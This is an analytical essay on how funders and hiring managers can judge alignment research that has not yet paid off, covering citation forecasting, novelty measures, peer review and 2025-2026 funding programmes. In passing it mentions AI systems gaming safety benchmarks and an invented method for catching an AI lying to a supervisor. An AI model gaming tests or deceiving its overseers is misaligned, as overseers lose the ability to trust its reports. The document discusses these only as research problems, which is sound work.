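The case for waiting is strongest for large sets of experiments that researchers can run in parallel. AI can already do much of the engineering, and the experiments will be more informative on later systems. Jurkovic also recommends delaying projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes that engineering much easier. Some experiments are still worth doing now, because developers need to make current systems safe and because a small early test can show that a whole line of work is misguided.

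Precisely stated mathematical problems can often wait too, as AI's solutions to some of Erdős's problems suggest. Deciding which theorems are worth proving is harder to leave to AI, because a proof checker can't confirm whether a theorem was worth proving.

Work on how to judge alignment research should come early, because people will need it before they can rely on AI to do the rest. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* makes a similar exception for benchmarks. A benchmark has to withstand AI systems that try to score well without being safe, and designing one takes careful thought about what safety means. Fixed tests will eventually become too easy to game, so researchers also need a process for replacing them.

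For long chains of theory such as agent foundations, the best time to start depends on the deadline. If it is fifteen years away, people may have time to finish the work themselves, and starting now also trains the researchers who will continue it. If it is three years away, they almost certainly can't finish without AI. They would do better to spend those years writing down the problem, which approaches have failed and how to recognise a solution, so that an AI or another researcher can continue the work.

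## Can early signs predict later worth?

Citation researchers have studied several possible early signs of a paper's later worth, including its first citations, how unusual its mix of sources is, and what reviewers thought of it. They usually score these signs against later citations, which measure attention rather than truth or usefulness. A funder who could predict later citations perfectly would still know only which work other scientists will notice.

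The strictest test of a forecasting method is to record its forecasts and wait, but for a sleeping beauty the wait could be fifty years. Researchers therefore usually run a backtest, in which they give the method only the early data on old papers and compare its forecasts with what happened later. The backtest is fair only if no information from the later years influenced the method.

### The first few years of citations

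The simplest forecast is that papers ahead in citations now will stay ahead. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) describes a 2013 study by Jian Wang as the most extensive test of this. Wang compared the early citations of papers published in 1980 with their totals after 31 years. The rank correlation between two such counts is 1 if they put the papers in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. *High-Ranked Social Science Journal Articles Can Be Identified from Early Citation Information* (Stern, 2014) lists Wang's correlations as 0.27 after one year, 0.75 after three, 0.87 after five and 0.95 after ten.

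These figures look high, and the 2015 review reports several other studies that found short counting periods good enough. But *Which percentile-based approach should be preferred for calculating normalized citation impact values?* (2013) calls Jian Wang's correlations low, and lower still for highly cited papers. It finds no reason to treat the first three to five years as a predictor.

The disagreement is partly about what the forecast is for. A method can score well across all papers by separating the rarely cited from the moderately cited, even if it can't identify the most cited. That may be enough for comparing two large departments, but not for finding the rare paper that will matter most. Early citations also count toward the final total, which raises the correlation between the two.

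Early counts are less reliable in some fields than in others. *Towards a new crown indicator* (2010) examined papers from 1999, and Stern gives the correlations between their early counts and their totals at the end of 2005:

| Citations counted to the end of | Mathematics | Biochemistry and molecular biology |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 2000 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 2001 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

Lists of the most cited papers also take longer to settle in mathematics than in physics. *Groups of Highly Cited Publications* (2013) reports that at least 80% of a list carried over from one counting period to the next only after three to four years in physics and five or more in mathematics. Judging theorems in agent foundations by their citations probably requires a similarly long wait.

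Stern's own results are more encouraging. More than half of the economics and political science articles in the top 20% by 2012 were already there in 2006, the year they were published. But the 8,715 economics articles had only 1,379 citations between them in 2006, so the top fifth, 1,743 articles, had to include some with no citations. Stern broke ties using the journal's impact factor, roughly the average number of citations its recent articles receive, so part of the early signal in economics came from where an article appeared. Stegehuis, Litvak and Waltman (2015), in *Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications*, combined the impact factor with first-year citations and found that both improved predictions. Their method gives a range of possible outcomes with probabilities, which is more useful than a single number when the outcome is this uncertain.

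### A formula for a paper's future

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, tried to forecast the whole course of a paper's citations. They assumed that papers with many citations attract new ones faster, that interest in any paper eventually fades, and that some papers appeal to their field more than others. From these assumptions they derived a formula for C(t), the total number of citations a paper has t years after publication:

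C(t) = m × [e^(λ × Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)) − 1]

Here m is the typical number of references in a paper, set at 30, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The other three quantities differ from paper to paper. Fitness, λ, measures how strongly the field responds to the paper. Immediacy, μ, sets how long the paper takes to collect the bulk of its citations, about e^μ years, so a higher value means a slower start. Longevity, σ, sets how gradually interest fades.

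A paper with a fitness of 1, an immediacy of 1.61 and a longevity of 1 would have about 19 citations after five years and 34 after ten. Its lifetime total would be about 52. This total is m × (e^λ − 1), where λ is the fitness, and it depends only on fitness. Doubling the fitness to 2 raises it to about 192.

Wang, Song and Barabási forecast a paper's citations by fitting the three quantities to its first five or ten years and extending the curve. They tested this on physics papers from the 1960s, predicting a range of likely citation totals for each. With five years of data, 93.5% of the papers were within their range thirty years after publication. Three older formulas underestimated the totals for more than half of the papers by over two standard deviations.

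Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014) repeated the analysis in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* and found that the forecasts were worse overall than using a paper's early citation count as the estimate of its final one. For 14.75% of papers, the fitted fitness was above 10 and the immediacy above 5. A fitness of 10 implies more than 660,000 lifetime citations, and an immediacy of 5 implies that most of them take about 148 years to arrive.

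In *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014), the model's creators attributed the problem to overfitting, which happens when a flexible formula fits chance variation in a short record. They said that standard methods could prevent this and that their model beat the early count even without them. In *Modeling and Predicting Popularity Dynamics via Reinforced Poisson Processes* (2014), Shen, Wang and colleagues demonstrated one such method, which pulls extreme fitness values towards those of other papers. For papers from the 1960s, the average error over the next ten years was about 8%. But they gave this version ten years of data and tested it only on papers with more than ten citations in their first five years.

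Guo and Suo (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying Long-term Scientific Impact"*, also claim that the derivation contains a mistake. Such a mistake would matter less for forecasting, because researchers can compare the formula with real citation histories whether or not it follows from the assumptions.

Reia and Fontanari (2021) found a more serious weakness in a longer backtest, *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*. They followed 4,669 physics papers from the 1960s for fifty years and sorted them into four groups by the shape of their citation histories. With ten years of data, the formula did very well for two groups containing 71.5% of the papers. For about half of those papers, however, the best forecast was that nobody would cite them again.

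The formula failed for a group of 374 papers whose citations picked up again about twenty years after publication, with an average error of about 40%. About 60% of these papers were among the most cited tenth of the whole sample, and they made up nearly half of that tenth. After two years they had about as many citations as the others, so nobody could have picked them out by their early counts. They weren't neglected, because Reia and Fontanari included only papers with at least ten citations in their first five years, about a fifth of the total.

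### Why such formulas miss sleeping beauties

Ke and colleagues argue that no citation model available in 2015 could predict delayed recognition. If citations attract further citations, papers that are cited often early on stay ahead, and the rest never collect many. Without Shen and colleagues' remedy, the model assigns a fitness of zero to any paper with no citations during the fitting period and predicts that it will never be cited.

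The 2013 formula can produce a late rise if the immediacy is high enough, though Ke and colleagues left open how well it could describe sleeping beauties. But describing a late rise afterwards is much easier than predicting it. Suppose one paper has a fitness of 0.08 and an immediacy of 1.1, and another has a fitness of 3 and an immediacy of 3.7, both with a longevity of 1. After five years, the formula gives each about two citations, which is far too few to show which curve a paper is on. The first ends up with about three citations and the second with more than 570.

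Events outside a paper's own record may also cause its awakening. Wang, Song and Barabási acknowledge that their model can't explain why Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi's work on random networks suddenly became popular four decades after publication, when a new science of networks emerged. A forecaster could not have predicted this field from the early citations. Similarly, a forecaster in 1965 trying to predict when someone would need Gallager's codes would have done better to study the falling cost of computing than the citations to his thesis.

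### Unusual combinations

A sign based on a paper's reference list would be available at publication, before citations accumulate. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, measured a paper's novelty by finding the pairs of journals in its references that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together. They gave each new pair a difficulty score and added up the scores.

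The difficulty score is 1 minus the similarity between the two journals' citation profiles, which record how often papers cite each of them alongside other journals. Suppose that papers from the previous three years cite the first journal alongside three others 3, 0 and 5 times, and the second alongside the same three 6, 2 and 3 times. The similarity is

(3×6 + 0×2 + 5×3) / (√(3² + 0² + 5²) × √(6² + 2² + 3²)) = 0.81

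The new pair adds only 0.19 to the paper's novelty because the two journals already belong to neighbouring literatures. A pair with no neighbours in common would add 1. One of the novel papers they describe showed how valproic acid, an epilepsy drug, acts on an enzyme. It cited 42 journals, which form 861 pairs, and 9 of those were new. The finding led to many studies of the drug as a cancer treatment.

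The effect sizes come from Wang, Veugelers and Stephan's 2016 summary of an earlier version of the study, which covered about 1.06 million articles from 2001. Of these, 11% made a new combination. An article counted as highly novel if its novelty score was in the top 1% of its field. Highly novel articles had 40% higher odds of becoming one of the 1% most cited in their field over fourteen years than comparable articles without new combinations. Their citation counts also varied 15% more, and they appeared in journals with an 18% lower impact factor.

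In the first three years, highly novel articles were less likely than others to be among the most cited. They gained an advantage in the fourth year, which then grew. Moderately novel articles had no significant advantage until at least the ninth year. Highly novel articles also did better in other fields than in their own, so specialists in an article's own field may be poorly placed to judge it.

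The advantage of highly novel papers is real, but it is small when choosing between individual papers. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of becoming a top paper, a highly novel one with 40% higher odds has about a 1.4% chance. The journal finding is also in dispute. *The Right Job and the Job Right* reports a similar long-term advantage, with about 50% higher odds of a big success, but finds that novel papers tend to appear in top journals.

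The novelty score also uses some hindsight. To exclude trivial combinations, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan counted a new pair only if another paper reused it within three years. Nobody could have calculated this score on the day of publication, and the rule favours combinations that other researchers had already begun to use.

*Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* looks for a more specific kind of novelty. It builds a network of scientific concepts and links two of them when a paper first combines them. Sometimes a new link joins the ends of a chain, forming a loop around combinations that nobody has tried. In 1994, for example, Leonard Adleman used DNA molecules to solve a route-finding problem. Earlier work had already linked DNA computing to problems of this type through image processing and then logic circuits. Adleman's paper closed the loop by joining the two ends, and just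 over two years later other researchers connected DNA computing directly to logic circuits.

Only 0.84% of papers opened a gap in this way. Compared with papers that made no new combination, they had 6.1% fewer citations after five years, moved ahead after about eight, and had 31.4% more after twenty. They also scored higher on a measure of delayed recognition. The pattern was much weaker for papers that combined two concepts for the first time without opening a gap, which had 1.9% fewer citations after five years and 6.0% more after twenty.

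The citation advantage held in other databases, but all the papers were old enough that their later success was already on record. The main analysis also used concept labels that a database had applied across the whole historical literature. These labels may not match the terms scientists used at the time, and a forecaster in 1994 would not have had them. Recognition doesn't always take long when a paper opens a gap. Adleman's paper, for example, had 253 citations within five years.

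### Papers that journals turned away

Unlike most of these methods, editors and reviewers have to judge a paper before its fate is known. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The journals accepted 62, and 757 of the others later appeared elsewhere, according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014).

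On average, the accepted papers received more citations than the rejected ones. Some of that advantage may have come from appearing in a famous journal. But papers rejected after review also received more citations than those that editors rejected without review, and neither group had appeared in the three journals. The decisions were therefore somewhat predictive of later citations.

Other studies also find that editors and reviewers have some skill, on average, at predicting citations. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that rejected papers received about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. In *What does peer review know?*, Clancy describes a study of economics journals in which rejected papers with better reviews later received more citations.

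The medical journals did much worse with the most successful papers. They had rejected all of the 14 most cited, 12 of them without review. But 92% of the papers that were eventually published had been rejected. If the editors had chosen at random, they would be expected to have accepted one of the top 14, with about a one in three chance of having accepted none. If accepted papers had been three times as likely as rejected ones to reach the top 14, the chance of finding none there would have been only about 5%.

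So the journals showed no sign of being good at spotting the most successful papers, but they weren't clearly biased against them either. Statsguy's *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?* makes a similar criticism of the claim that reviewers reject groundbreaking work, and adds that citations are a crude measure of how groundbreaking a paper is. Rejection without review is an especially uncertain signal. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* describes a test in which several editors of one journal screened the same submissions and agreed only modestly.

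### Prize-winning papers and language models

Some researchers have tried to identify major discoveries from the network of citations around them. One common index sorts later papers into those that cite a discovery but none of its sources, those that cite both, and those that cite only the sources. The index is the first count minus the second, divided by the total. If the three counts are 6, 2 and 2, the index is 0.4. A high value suggests that the discovery has replaced the work it built on.

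In *Measuring the Potential of Scientific Literature*, James (2025) proposes a related measure and claims it can identify transformative research in advance. James tested it on 712 papers that had already won Nobel Prizes, using citations accumulated since publication. The winning physics papers averaged 1,397 citations. Distinguishing papers from others after they have gathered so many citations doesn't test whether the measure can forecast, and it can't be used on a new paper until others have cited it.

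Language models can assess a proposal before it has any citations, but they are hard to test on old work. If a model is asked to judge Gallager's thesis, its training data probably included the fact that his codes succeeded. Researchers therefore test models on results that were published after the training data ended or are unpublished.

In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues showed language models and neuroscientists two versions of a study's abstract, one with altered results. The models picked the real one 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%. The experiments were already finished, so this tested whether the models could recognise a plausible result, not whether they could tell which studies would matter.

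In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied a problem closer to the one funders face, predicting which of two competing AI research ideas would do better on standard benchmarks. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 for the task and let it search for related papers. It chose correctly 77% of the time on ideas published after the original model's training data ended. In a comparison on language-processing research, it scored 64%, while human experts scored 49%, about the same as guessing. It also scored 64% on unpublished ideas, for which it could not have seen the results.

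This is better evidence of foresight than a pattern found in old citations, but researchers could test these ideas within months. The system had learned from thousands of pairs in which experiments had already shown which idea was better. Researchers can't assemble a similar set for scalable oversight of systems more capable than people, because they haven't run any of those experiments.

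## How should funders and hiring managers judge work that has not yet paid off?

Funders can misjudge work that has not yet paid off, either by rejecting work that later proves important or by supporting work only because the researchers say it will pay off later.

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work but urged him to drop the third, a method for altering a chosen gene in mammalian cells, because they thought the new DNA would almost never reach its matching place in the genome (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011, *Incentives and Creativity*). Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway and within four years had strong evidence that it worked. The next reviewers wrote that they were glad he had ignored the advice, and in 2007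 he shared a Nobel Prize for the method.

Capecchi called this a big gamble, because failure would have ended his NIH funding. Other scientists have presumably ignored similar advice and lost their grants, but few people tell their stories.

Funders rarely find out that they have rejected good work, because most applicants move on to something else. They can also take years to notice that they are supporting hopeless work if the researchers keep saying the real test is still to come.

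High stakes make projects with a distant payoff more tempting to fund. If a project costs $100,000 and success would be worth $5 million, it breaks even at a 2% chance of success. If its author says it could help prevent a catastrophe and would be worth $5 billion, the break-even chance falls to 0.002%. No panel can tell a chance that small from zero, so a panel using this test would have to fund almost everyone who applied. Most applicants in AI safety can claim similar stakes, so a panel does better to compare their chances of success.

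### A scenario for every project

Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, makes a related objection in *What just happened?* (2026), published on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers publish their work. He argues that the future could go in so many ways that researchers can nearly always find a scenario in which their work helps. Their desire for money, prestige or importance can then determine which scenario they believe in.

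One of Ngo's examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the internet. He recalls a colleague arguing in 2021 that this was alignment research, because a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project, which became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Ngo also criticises people who argued that speeding up AI now would leave less room for a sudden jump later. He thinks they picked whichever part of AI development they wanted to speed up and assumed that something else would limit the overall pace.

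Ngo aims the objection mainly at practical work inside AI companies, and he is enthusiastic about agent foundations. But theorists have even more freedom to choose a convenient scenario, because their work is further from being tested.

Ngo proposes that people state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, admit when events disprove one of those beliefs, and say so when their reasons change. If an argument rests on a hard-to-check claim about what would otherwise have happened, he would treat it as a rationalisation unless the person making it has shown unusual integrity, for example by criticising a powerful employer.

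A commenter named Lukas agreed that rationalisation is common but thought such a strict rule would exclude too much good work. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, thinks Ngo overrates people's ability to recognise real progress by argument alone. Marks thinks practical applications help separate real insights from illusory ones, and warned that without them people can fall for intellectual fads. Ngo replied that researchers learn very little by asking only whether a method works, and learn more by trying to explain what surprises them.

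Another commenter, Raemon, argued that an early start matters most for problems that are hard to see, because companies will eventually work on the obvious ones anyway. Raemon accepted that most of this early work may be useless, but thought that even a record of which approaches failed would save time later.

Jan Kulveit pointed out that researchers get almost no credit for what they choose not to do. In early 2023 his research group in Prague discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thinking. The group didn't publish the ideas, and for some time it had trouble keeping staff and raising money. A hiring manager who counts only publications would prefer a candidate who had published those ideas.

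Lukas is probably right that banning speculative arguments would do more harm than good. Asking authors to say in advance what would count against their work is a milder rule, and following it takes an honest researcher very little effort.

### Checks that need no final payoff

A panel can ask five questions about a piece of work long before anyone knows whether it will pay off:

1. Did the author say what capability or event would make the work testable?
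2. Has that event happened, and if so, what did the test show?
3. Has the work led to correct intermediate results, such as proofs, small experiments or forecasts that came true?
4. Have other people built on it or reached the same result independently?
5. Would it still apply if developers changed the design of AI systems?

A useful answer to the first question has to be specific enough for a panel to check. An example is "when a model can write an argument that misleads most non-experts." An answer like "when AI is advanced enough" is too vague, because the date can always be put off by another year.

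A correct forecast is evidence only for the claim it was based on. Ngo credits Paul Christiano with correctly predicting that AI would improve gradually, but says that people then treated this as support for OpenAI's research and strategy, which didn't follow from it. Similarly, Velikovsky was right that Venus is hot, but that didn't make his account of the planet's origin correct.

Independent rediscovery is good evidence that an idea is right, because two groups are unlikely to make the same mistake separately. It also suggests that the field might have found the idea without the original author, as it did with Gallager's codes. This matters to a funder who wants to know what difference a grant would make.

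The design question has already mattered once. According to Ngo, one DeepMind team was training virtual characters in simulated worlds around 2018, and the few people there who thought seriously about human-level AI expected it to need some kind of body. A safety method that relied on those simulated bodies would have been little help with the language models that came next.

### An invented researcher

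Suppose that Lena Ortiz published a theory paper in 2019 about how a supervisor could catch an AI system in a lie by asking it many questions about the same event and looking for contradictions. Ortiz proved that, under certain assumptions, the computing power needed to keep a lie consistent grows rapidly with the number of questions, while the computing power needed to tell the truth stays low. The paper has eight citations, five from Ortiz's own work. In late 2026, Ortiz applies for a two-year grant to continue the research.

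Suppose the panel starts with a 5% chance that the method is sound, or odds of 1 to 19, and that 60% of sound methods pass a first test like this one, compared with 15% of unsound ones. A pass multiplies the odds by 4, giving 4 to 19, or a chance of about 17%. A failure multiplies them by 40/85, which lowers the chance to about 2.4%.

An independent proof of the same result by another group, supported by that group's own experiments, might be five times as likely for a sound method as for an unsound one. Together with a passed test, it raises the odds that the method is sound to 20 to 19, or 51%. But if the group began its work after hearing that Ortiz's test had succeeded, the two results aren't independent, and multiplying the odds by five would overstate the case.

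Perhaps the paper said that the method could be tested once a model could maintain a false story through fifty questions, and models reached that point in 2023. If nobody has run the test since, not even Ortiz, that is a bad sign. If unsound methods are twice as likely as sound ones to go untested in this way, the chance that this method is sound falls to 2.6%.

| What the panel finds | Chance the method is sound | A reasonable decision |
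|---|---|---|
| No test named and no intermediate results | At most 5% | Reject, and invite Ortiz to name a test |
| A clear test, but models aren't ready for it | About 5% | Offer a small grant for a simplified version |
| Test possible since 2023, but nobody has run it | 2.6% | Pay for the test only |
| Test failed | 2.4% | Reject, unless Ortiz can explain the failure and fix it |
| Test passed | 17% | Fund the two years |
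| Test passed and another group agrees independently | 51% | Fund the two years and recruit others |

These percentages depend on invented numbers, but they show how much the verdict can change while the citation count stays the same. They also show that other things matter besides the chance of success. A method that nobody has tested and one that has failed its test have almost the same chance of being sound, but the panel could learn a lot about the untested one from a $5,000 experiment.

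A sound method can still be useless. Suppose the proof works only for systems that keep their beliefs in a separate, readable store, and there is a 10% chance that future systems will have one. Even with a 51% chance of being sound, the method has only about a 5% chance of being useful. The panel might pay Ortiz to remove that assumption before funding anything else.

A hiring manager has to judge Ortiz as well as the paper. If the method failed but Ortiz designed a fair test, published the result and worked out which assumption was wrong, that is a good reason to hire her. It would be a bad sign if she had accepted the test in 2019 and decided only after the failure that the real test needed more capable models. Her other work matters too, because most scientists who had a late success also had papers that colleagues noticed at the usual speed. If all her work has gone unnoticed, the claim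 that she is ahead of her time is another case of the Mendel syndrome.

### Giving researchers more time

The best evidence on patient funding comes from biology, where Azoulay and colleagues compared two ways of supporting American scientists. A standard NIH grant pays for a defined project and comes up for renewal after three to five years. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a non-profit research organisation, chooses people instead of projects and lets them change direction. Its appointments usually last five years, and it typically renews them at least once. Scientists whose appointments are not renewed get two more years of funding while they look for other money.

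The institute's first review is lenient. About 15% of the scientists lost their appointment at that review, and 28% of those who remained lost theirs at the second. Recent achievements clearly affected the decision only at the second review.

Azoulay and colleagues studied 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995, and a comparison group of 393 who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but still needed grants from the NIH or other funders. After dropping 49 people with no close match in the other group, they gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the appointees, and compared how each group's output changed over time.

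Appointment was associated with 39% more papers, 55% more papers among the most cited 5%, and 97% more among the most cited 1%. The appointees also had 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse in citations than anything they had published before their appointment. The number of flops therefore seems to have risen roughly in line with total output, while the number of papers in the top 1% rose much faster. This comparison is approximate because the figures come from different statistical methods.

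For the first three years, the two groups did about equally well. A clear gap appeared only after four or five years, so a funder who checked after three would have concluded that the extra freedom made no difference.

The institute didn't choose scientists at random, however, and its judges may have picked people who were about to do something new anyway. Azoulay and colleagues matched the groups on their past records, but couldn't match them on ambitions that didn't yet show in their papers. The appointees also had more money, and they didn't publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. They may have attracted better students too. Even if the programme caused the improvement, the long terms, freedom, feedback and money came together, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

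All the appointees were already outstanding scientists, so we can learn little from the results about giving an unproven theorist five years of freedom. The results also rely mainly on citations as a measure of success. But alignment funders could copy the two-stage review. At the first review, they would ask whether the researcher had tried something new and been honest about what failed, and they would ask for results only at the second. With five-year terms, that would take ten years, which may be too long if powerful AI arrives early. Nobody knows whether shorter terms would have the same effect.

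### Spreading the bets

A funder who can't tell which long shot will succeed can support several. If each of twenty independent projects has a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.97^20 = 46%

The funder should expect most of the projects to fail, and there is a 54% chance that all of them will. The funder would need 76 such projects for a 90% chance of at least one success.

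Each project also has to be worth funding on its own. Of papers ignored for their first five years, only 0.3% went on to be even moderately cited. If each project had the same chance of success, twenty of them would have a 6% chance of producing at least one success.

Projects in the same field are rarely independent. Suppose that all twenty rely on one assumption, such as that people can understand a model's internal workings in detail. The assumption has a 30% chance of being true. If it is true, each project has a 10% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each project still has a 3% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to

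0.3 × (1 − 0.9^20) = 26%

Adding more projects of this kind can never raise the chance above 30%. Dividing the same twenty projects among four unrelated assumptions helps much more:

| How the twenty projects are related | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Independent | 46% |
| Four groups of five, each with its own assumption | 41% |
| One shared assumption | 26% |
| All succeed or fail together | 3% |

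The average number of successes is 0.6 in every row, but correlation concentrates them in fewer possible futures. That is a serious problem if one working method would be enough. Twenty students of the same supervisor, for example, are likely to share assumptions that none of them has written down. A funder can reduce the correlation by asking applicants what they take for granted and then looking for proposals that rest on different assumptions.

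### Changing the verdict later

Some institutions review old work on a schedule. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, gives a Test of Time award to papers from about ten years earlier. In 2023 it chose a 2013 paper on word2vec, a method for turning words into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. The award in a sense corrected another conference's rejection of the first word2vec paper, but other researchers had already cited the work tens of thousands of times. Awards like this mostly confirm what a field already believes. A review after ten years would also have been too early for Gallager's codes.

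Retroactive funding pays for work after it has proved useful, on the principle that people can agree more easily on what has helped than on what will help. Optimism, a cryptocurrency project, has used it since 2021 to reward makers of useful software. In AI safety, Ngo mentions that the investor Jaan Tallinn gave money to several people in recognition of their earlier contributions.

Retroactive funding works better as an addition to ordinary grants than as a replacement for them. Researchers need income before a reward arrives, and the reward has to be very large to justify a long shot. A project that costs $100,000 and has a 3% chance of success would need a reward of about $3.3 million to break even on average. Few researchers could take that gamble without an investor, and the investor would have to believe that someone will still be there to pay in ten years.

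Neither awards nor retroactive payments help much with work that everyone has forgotten. To find such work, a funder could reread a random sample of old rejections every few years. If it reread 100 of 740 rejected proposals after five years and 3 now looked like mistakes, that would suggest about 22 mistakes among all 740. With so small a sample, the true number could plausibly be between about 5 and 60, but even a rough estimate would be useful because few funders know how often they reject good work. The funder should also mix in some proposals it accepted, without telling the readers which are which, so that they can compare the two groups.

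Judging work that has not yet paid off depends on good records. A funder could require every final report to state the problem, the approaches that failed and the event that would make the work testable. The funder could then reopen the file when that event happens, even if the author has left the field.

MIRI kept most of its later research private because it worried about speeding up AI. Ngo counts this in its favour, but it means outsiders can't judge or continue the work. One commenter suggested publishing a hash of each sensitive idea, a short code computed from a text that lets an author prove later that the text existed without revealing it now. Another commenter had considered this but found that writing an idea down well enough to prove its value took too much effort. A hash would also help only with credit, since nobody can resume research from it.

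### What alignment funders did in 2025 and 2026

The largest AI safety funder has been cautious about abstract theory. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) listed 21 research areas in *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to its call for proposals in technical AI safety. It set a high bar for work on the nature of agency and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, and advised applicants with more than one idea to choose a different area. It expected to spend about $40 million on the call over five months, and possibly much more.

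The guide gives two reasons for the high bar on agency research. The first is that the subject has "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", a judgement about the field's record that the slow progress of agent foundations supports. The second is that the organisation's staff might not be able to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. That limit on the staff's expertise isn't evidence about the quality of the work, and a funder could address it by hiring reviewers who know the subject.

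Open Philanthropy invited some theoretical work. One of its favourite topics for strong theorists was estimating how often a model will misbehave in very rare cases, the problem behind ARC's heuristic arguments. It preferred test cases where researchers could check their estimates by brute-force sampling. Researchers explaining why neural networks learn what they do had to check their claims on real networks. For new approaches to superintelligence, it asked for a record of progress in a field with little feedback, and offered planning grants of three or six months. These conditions resemble the checks on intermediate results, and a planning grant lets a funder learn more cheaply before making a large commitment.

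The British government was more open to theory from other fields. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced grants from a £27 million international programme. Reviewers shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications. They judged proposals partly on feasibility and on whether anyone could act on the results. The 60 winners included mathematicians, learning theorists and economists. One team is applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems, and another is looking for training methods with more predictable outcomes. Drawing on different fields should also make the projects less likely to share a mistaken assumption.

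The February announcement said applications for another round would open in the summer. A later notice, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers can't easily plan ten years of theory around funding that changes this quickly.

Other funders have looked for work that companies are unlikely to pay for. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* supports basic research on the risks that arise when many AI systems interact. The foundation expects market forces to solve some but not all of these problems.

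Money may now be less scarce than people who can judge how to spend it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. At $300,000 a grant, that would be 100 grants, or about two a week. Few people could follow a difficult proof, question its assumptions and talk to its critics at that speed, so theory that takes a long time to understand is at a disadvantage even if nobody is biased against it.

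Most AI safety funding also comes from one organisation. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 overview of who pays for AI safety, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million in 2025. That is nearly three quarters of the total for the funders it lists, though the figures are rough, include some double counting and cover more than research. If Coefficient Giving's staff underrate a line of theory, supporters of that work have few other funders to approach. Plans for 2026 would reduce Coefficient Giving's share to a little over half, mainly because Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and the OpenAI Foundation expect to give much more. Funding would then depend less on one organisation's judgement, provided the other two don't simply copy it.
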